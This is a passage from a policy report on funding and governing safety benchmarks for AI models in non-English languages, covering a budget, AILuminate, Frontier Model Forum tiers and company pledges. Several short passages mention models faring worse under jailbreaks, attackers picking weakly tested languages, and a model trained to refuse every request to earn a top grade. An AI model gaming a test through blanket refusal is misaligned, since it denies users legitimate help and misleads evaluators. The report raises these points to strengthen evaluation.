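The budget below covers a team that builds and runs a safety benchmark in three languages and audits two systems in use. Few organisations in the four regions publish what they pay, so some figures come from the projects described earlier and others are allowances.

The budget sets hourly pay at $13.50, the rate Tattle paid in India. ILINA's 2024 stipends in Kenya come to about the same rate if they covered only the project stage.

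Salaries are harder to estimate. The budget uses $38,000 a year, roughly the annual equivalent of the stipends on the three-month Cape Town fellowship. This may be too high for many cities, because the fellowship recruited internationally, and it may be too low for a senior statistician.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 3.5 full-time posts at $38,000 a year, plus 20% for taxes and benefits | $478,800 |
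| Writers | 1,000 prompts per language, 20 minutes each | $13,500 |
| Reviewers | Three people per prompt, 5 minutes each | $10,100 |
| Workshops and counselling | $5,000 per language | $15,000 |
| Judge validation | 400 answers a year for each of five models in each language; two people, 2 minutes each | $16,200 |
| Model runs | Five models, four times a year, plus a yearly test of agents | $54,000 |
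| Rented GPUs | $1,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Two audits | $60,000 each, besides staff time | $120,000 |
| Upkeep | A third of the prompts replaced in each of years two and three; $15,000 for equipment and backup power | $30,800 |
| Overheads | 15% for rent, accounting and administration | $116,200 |
| **Total** | | **$890,600** |

The full-time staff are a lead who knows statistics, an engineer and a coordinator for the writers and reviewers. A lawyer works half-time on access and privacy.

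The budget allows 20 minutes to write each prompt, based on Tattle's workshops. If all 24 experts attended every session, they spent 216 hours on 852 prompts, or about 15 minutes per prompt. The budget allows more time because Tattle could not check its prompts fully in the time it had. Checking 400 answers by hand is enough to estimate an unsafe rate of around 10 per cent to within three percentage points, even if the judge model turns out to be useless.

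Each round of tests runs every prompt five times on each model, producing 300,000 answers a year. The budget allows 3,500 tokens per answer, because text in some scripts takes many tokens and many models write out their reasoning. At $5 per million tokens, the answers cost $5,250 a year, and judging them is estimated to cost the same. The agent test adds $7,500 a year, at about $500 for each model in each language.

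The GPU allowance should be enough for small open-weight models but not for the largest ones. Dias reports that Google's cloud service charges from about $500 a month for its weakest GPUs to $64,000 for its most powerful. One month of the most powerful GPUs would therefore cost more than three years of model runs.

The audit costs are the least certain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their own audits as small engagements on modest budgets, but give no prices. The $60,000 estimate allows for 40 days of an experienced outside auditor at $750 a day, $15,000 for interviews and travel, and $15,000 for legal work and secure handling of records. If each audit cost twice as much, the total would rise by about 15 per cent.

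Salaries affect the total budget most. At $20,000 a post, it falls to about $630,000, and at $60,000 it rises to about $1.21 million. Doubling the hourly rate for every writer, reviewer and annotator would add only 7 per cent, so funders have no good financial reason to economise on the people who know the language.

These figures also show how badly existing grants fit the work. LINGUA Africa's maximum for a benchmark project, $100,000 in cash, would fund this team for about four months. The accompanying $100,000 in credits is more than the team would spend on computing in three years. Evaluation teams of this kind need more cash and fewer credits.

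### Matching the evaluation to the grant

A full audit at $60,000 would cost more than the cash in a LINGUA Africa data grant, and about a quarter of the cash in its largest grant. It would add 3 per cent to the cost of a $2 million government system. If every grantee had to buy the same audit, small local groups would stop applying, and large foreign organisations with compliance departments would take their place.

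The obligation should therefore depend on what a system can do to people. A project that only collects speech needs a check on consent and privacy. A farming or health chatbot needs tests in its own languages and a short outside assessment. At the salary assumed above, ten days of an evaluator's time cost about $2,100, or 4 per cent of a $50,000 grant. A system that ranks patients, flags children or decides who gets welfare should have a full audit with a published report, however small the grant. If an audit would use up the grant, the funder has to add money for it or not fund the system.

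Costs should also fall with practice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that the method from their assessments with GIZ is public, so the next team pays only to apply it. A funder could also pay one regional evaluator directly to serve its small grantees, sparing them both the bill and the work of choosing an auditor.

If deployment budgets paid for the two audits, as the first of the five conditions proposes, the team's own grant would fall to about $750,000. Even at the full cost of nearly $300,000 a year, one per cent of the estimated $350 million to $600 million in annual AI funding for development would support 12 to 20 such teams. The four regions probably have too few experienced evaluators to staff that many at once. Funders could start with a few teams, include paid trainee posts in each, and add more teams as trainees become able to lead them.

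## What industry consortia would need to do

A foundation can pay a team in Accra to build a safety benchmark in Twi, but it cannot make an AI company run that benchmark before releasing a model. Companies in a consortium can agree on one test, run it on all their models, publish comparable results and give outside researchers the same terms of access. A single company has little reason to publish its results first, because a poor score in Hausa makes it look worse than rivals that never tested, but that disadvantage largely disappears if they all publish together.

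### MLCommons and AILuminate

AILuminate is the closest thing to a shared industry test. MLCommons uses it to test a chatbot in one language for 12 kinds of harm, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and grades the chatbot against a reference based on small open-weight models.

| Grade | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
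| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

Relative grades are useful for comparing models in one language but can hide a gap between languages. Suppose the reference that models are graded against gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of English prompts and 6 per cent of Hindi ones. If MLCommons recalculates the reference for each language, a model with the same two rates is graded "Good" in both, although it gives unsafe answers three times as often in Hindi. These rates are invented, but small open-weight models tend to have the largest gaps between languages. Publishing the percentage of unsafe answers beside each grade would show the gap.

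Progress on new languages has been slow. In a February 2025 Business Wire release, MLCommons promised Chinese and Hindi versions later that year. In June 2026, its website still listed Hindi as in development and Chinese as both covered and in development. A full version needs 24,000 prompts, including the practice set, and Tattle's Hindi set has less than a tenth of that number. Price may be part of the problem, since MLCommons considered Tattle's bid expensive.

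Few of the published results for languages other than English help a buyer choose a model. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades three models, all from 2024. In a Chinese trial version, MLCommons rated three of 15 systems "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair", but withheld their names because the test was unfinished. Both editions omit one model each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. MLCommons says the providers of such models either prohibit benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results.

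A good grade is also weak evidence of how a model handles deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse when evaluators tried to jailbreak it. MLCommons has a draft jailbreaking benchmark in English and is working on attacks in Chinese and Hindi.

A newer MLCommons project gives regional partners more authority. Each prompt pairs a picture with a question, such as a photo of an unfamiliar bottle in a shop with "Is this safe to drink?" The bottle might hold cleaning fluid or a local drink, and models recognise objects from poorer countries less reliably. According to MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), partners had written and checked more than 7,000 such prompts from four places by March 2026, and MLCommons planned a first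 release that summer. The partners, which include the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, decide what counts as an acceptable answer in their own culture. Kenya had no comparable say over scoring in the safety institutes' joint exercises.

The project still has two weaknesses. Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead it, although both companies develop models that the benchmark could test. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* lists work in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, "among others", but does not mention Spanish, Portuguese or any African language.

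Some of the prompts also concern etiquette. In one, a user asks about giving a clock to a retiring Chinese colleague, and a good answer warns that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one about funerals. MLCommons should report scores for etiquette prompts separately from scores for prompts about dangers such as drinking cleaning fluid, because a single score that combined embarrassing mistakes with potentially deadly ones would be hard to interpret.

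### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's members can test their own models before release without asking anyone for access. In July 2026, the Forum published a brief on testing models in many languages for risks related to cyberattacks and to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody can test models in depth in all of the world's 7,000 languages, so the Forum suggested three tiers.

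| Languages | Testing |
|---|---|
| High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of hostile groups, language family, script and available resources | Full |
| Additional languages | Basic |
| Low-resource languages | A minimum safety standard and some targeted research |

Jailbreaking tests would cover more languages than this, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few ordinary users write in.

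The tiers are a proposal that members have not pledged to adopt. The Forum does not assign languages to the tiers or set dates. It also does not define the minimum standard, which matters most to speakers of languages such as Twi and Khmer.

The criteria suit weapons risks better than everyday harms. The presence of hostile groups is a sensible reason to test whether a model will help with a chemical attack, but the danger from bad medical advice depends more on how many people ask models medical questions and whether they can see a doctor. A consortium that adopts tiers should therefore rank languages separately for severe misuse and for everyday harm.

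The Forum also wants evaluators to measure uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. For Swahili, evaluators would first have to find out what someone can learn by searching the web in Swahili. If little technical material exists in Swahili, the same answer may help a person who reads only Swahili more than one who reads English. This work needs people who know both the language and the weapons, and the Forum acknowledges that they are scarce.

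It also recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately. A dangerous answer in Yoruba may come from weak training or from a filter that cannot process Yoruba, and the two problems need different fixes.

### The GSMA and the AI Verify Foundation

The GSMA published its African benchmark without scores for any model. Running all 4,216 prompts five times would cost about $370 per model, or $3,700 for ten models, using the assumptions in the three-year budget above. Judging the answers would cost about the same amount again, and native speakers would need to check a sample.

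Mobile operators are more likely to buy advanced language models than to develop them, which gives the GSMA a kind of influence that MLCommons lacks. If the largest operators in Africa asked every supplier for safety scores in their customers' languages, suppliers would have a commercial reason to run the tests needed to produce them.

The AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot, which matched 17 organisations with specialist testers, offers a model for testing systems already in use. Matching can help both sides, because a bank or hospital may not know whom to ask for an outside test and a new testing firm may struggle to find its first client. But the pilot is weak evidence of lasting demand, because an organisation may take part once and never pay for another test. A similar scheme in Nairobi or São Paulo should reserve some places for local testers.

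### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international AI summit. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) names 11 of the companies that signed, and another account puts the total at 13. Of the 11, seven are North American (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket), with none from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

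The companies voluntarily agreed to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports that the testing will cover "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". The companies can choose the tools, the benchmarks and which of their systems to test first. They also promised to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages.

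Mint's *India unveils frontier AI commitments to drive measurable outcomes* (2026) describes the framework as an attempt to get companies beyond broad pledges, but the reported language promise contains almost nothing measurable. It doesn't specify which languages it covers or how many. The reported deadline, the next summit in Geneva in 2027, applies only to the usage statistics. The promise concerns multilingual "capabilities", so a company could apparently keep it by testing one model's reading comprehension in Hindi without publishing the results.

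By December 2026, there was little public evidence of what the companies had delivered on languages. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced that it was building tests of farming and legal tasks with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, with help from experts from Indian non-profits. It had already improved its training data in ten Indian languages, but that work began before the pledge. Sivaram's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* describes OpenAI's IndQA benchmark, which covers 12 languages and ten subjects. IndQA tests reasoning and cultural knowledge, but not safety.

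No signatory appears to have published a list of the languages it tested under the pledge, though some may have tested without announcing it. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that began with the G7 countries.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the pledge as a major advance but warns that it could become a box-ticking exercise. The paper calls for companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consult what has improved. It also argues that a test should match how people will use the system. For example, a health test translated from English may miss Indian users' questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

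### Six duties and how to check them

The gaps in these efforts suggest six duties that a consortium could make a condition of membership. Outsiders would need to be able to check compliance with each one, because members have an incentive to say they have complied.

| Duty | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Report results for each language | A public table with the percentage of unsafe answers for every model and language, with untested combinations left blank |
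| Validate judge models in each language | Each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of answers that people checked |
| Run regionally built benchmarks before release | The score, test date and exact version in the documents published with the model |
| Give researchers renewable access and a right to publish | The written terms, and yearly counts of applications and refusals by country |
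| Pay for the upkeep of test sets | Each member's contribution, and the date and number of the latest new prompts |
| Share votes on harm categories and scoring | The names of the voters and a record of each decision |

Publishing a table of results by language, with blank cells where results are missing, would be an easy way to put pressure on providers. MLCommons already does something similar by naming the models that providers have kept out of its results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends more detail, including separate results for dialects, kinds of harm and methods of attack, along with how often the human raters disagreed.

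Validating judges is cheap when companies share the cost. At the earlier budget's rate of $360 a year for each model in each language, covering 15 models in 20 languages would cost $108,000 a year, or less than $10,000 for each of the 11 named New Delhi signatories. The consortium would also have to recruit annotators in all 20 languages, which would probably be harder than finding the money.

Outsiders cannot watch a company test an unreleased model, but they can run the same benchmark on the released version and compare the scores. A large difference would suggest that the company changed the model after the test, used different settings or misreported the result.

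A consortium could also replace separate access programmes with one application that covers every member's models for three years. The common terms should state how long a company may review a paper before publication and should bar it from vetoing the paper. Companies that signed the safety section of the European code of practice could also apply the code's limit on publication delays to tests of everyday harms.

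Upkeep costs little too. At the rates in the earlier budget, replacing a third of a 1,000-prompt set each year costs about $2,600 per language, or roughly $52,000 for 20 languages. The consortium would also have to pay staff to coordinate the work.

Sharing votes is harder because companies pay most of a consortium's costs and may expect to control it. One compromise would let all members vote on the common categories but give institutions from a region the final say on scoring in its languages. Under that arrangement, an Indian partner could have changed the rule Tattle's experts objected to, which covered factual information about crimes.

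These duties also need a penalty for noncompliance. A consortium could bar a company from advertising its grade until it has tested its system in the agreed languages. MLCommons already restricts how developers cite old AILuminate results, so this would extend an existing practice.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that consortium members judge themselves, because these companies help write the tests, fund the consortium and can keep poor results private. MLCommons withholds the official prompts, applies the same judges to every model and designed its AILuminate benchmark with outside bodies such as the AI Verify Foundation. These safeguards make scores harder to manipulate, but they don't address companies that refuse to take part.

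Companies' record on earlier promises is mixed. Researchers scored companies on eight voluntary AI commitments, and the six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. But the average across all the companies for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. The Forum's members are also among the largest AI companies, so their better scores may reflect bigger compliance teams rather than membership itself.

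Outside checks would be more convincing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment in September 2026 centred on independent audits and internal controls. Nvidia and xAI have therefore accepted outside scrutiny in principle, although the AILuminate editions described above include no models from either company. Auditors could also check the language duties if the companies included them in the scope. Bhatia and colleagues warn that some current access schemes let companies select their own evaluators, so a regional panel should choose the auditors.

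A shared test may also encourage developers to train their models to pass it. MLCommons guards against this mainly by keeping its prompts secret. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate* reports that none of the models in the first round had been exposed to the prompts beforehand. Some training to the test is desirable, since training a model on thousands of Hindi prompts will probably make it safer in Hindi. It becomes a problem when the model learns the style of the prompts and fails on anything else. Regional teams can detect this by writing new prompts each year without seeing the old ones.

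AILuminate's grade counts only unsafe answers, so a developer could earn an "Excellent" rating in Hindi by training a model to refuse every request. Consortia would therefore need to add harmless prompts in each language and score wrongful refusals separately.

Another objection is that companies will avoid small markets if each new language brings new obligations. The Chinese AILuminate trial tested only systems whose documentation claimed full support for Chinese. Under a similar rule for Twi, a company could avoid the test by not claiming to support Twi, while its chatbot still answered Twi speakers. Basing the duty to test on use would be better. Companies can count the prompts they receive in each language, and they have promised to publish usage statistics by the Geneva summit. If they broke those down by language, a consortium could require testing in every language above a set number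 of users.

The Forum addresses the burden of testing in many languages with a system of tiers, which is reasonable as long as the lowest tier has substantive requirements. The cost of the tests alone is unlikely to drive a large company out of a market. A small developer in Kampala would find it much harder to cover 20 languages, so fees and duties should depend on a company's size and on where people use its model.

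Export controls and dangerous content limit what companies can share. The Forum's solution of vetted access and published overall results suits weapons and advanced cyberattacks. But only one of AILuminate's 12 categories is specifically about weapons capable of mass harm, so these limits don't justify withholding Hausa scores for medical advice or hate speech.

Even the scores can help an attacker, because a table showing that a model is weakest in Khmer also shows which language to use. For severe risks, the consortium could give the company a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to fix the fault before publishing the score. For everyday harms, the case for immediate publication is stronger, because a clinic already using the model in Khmer needs the warning most.
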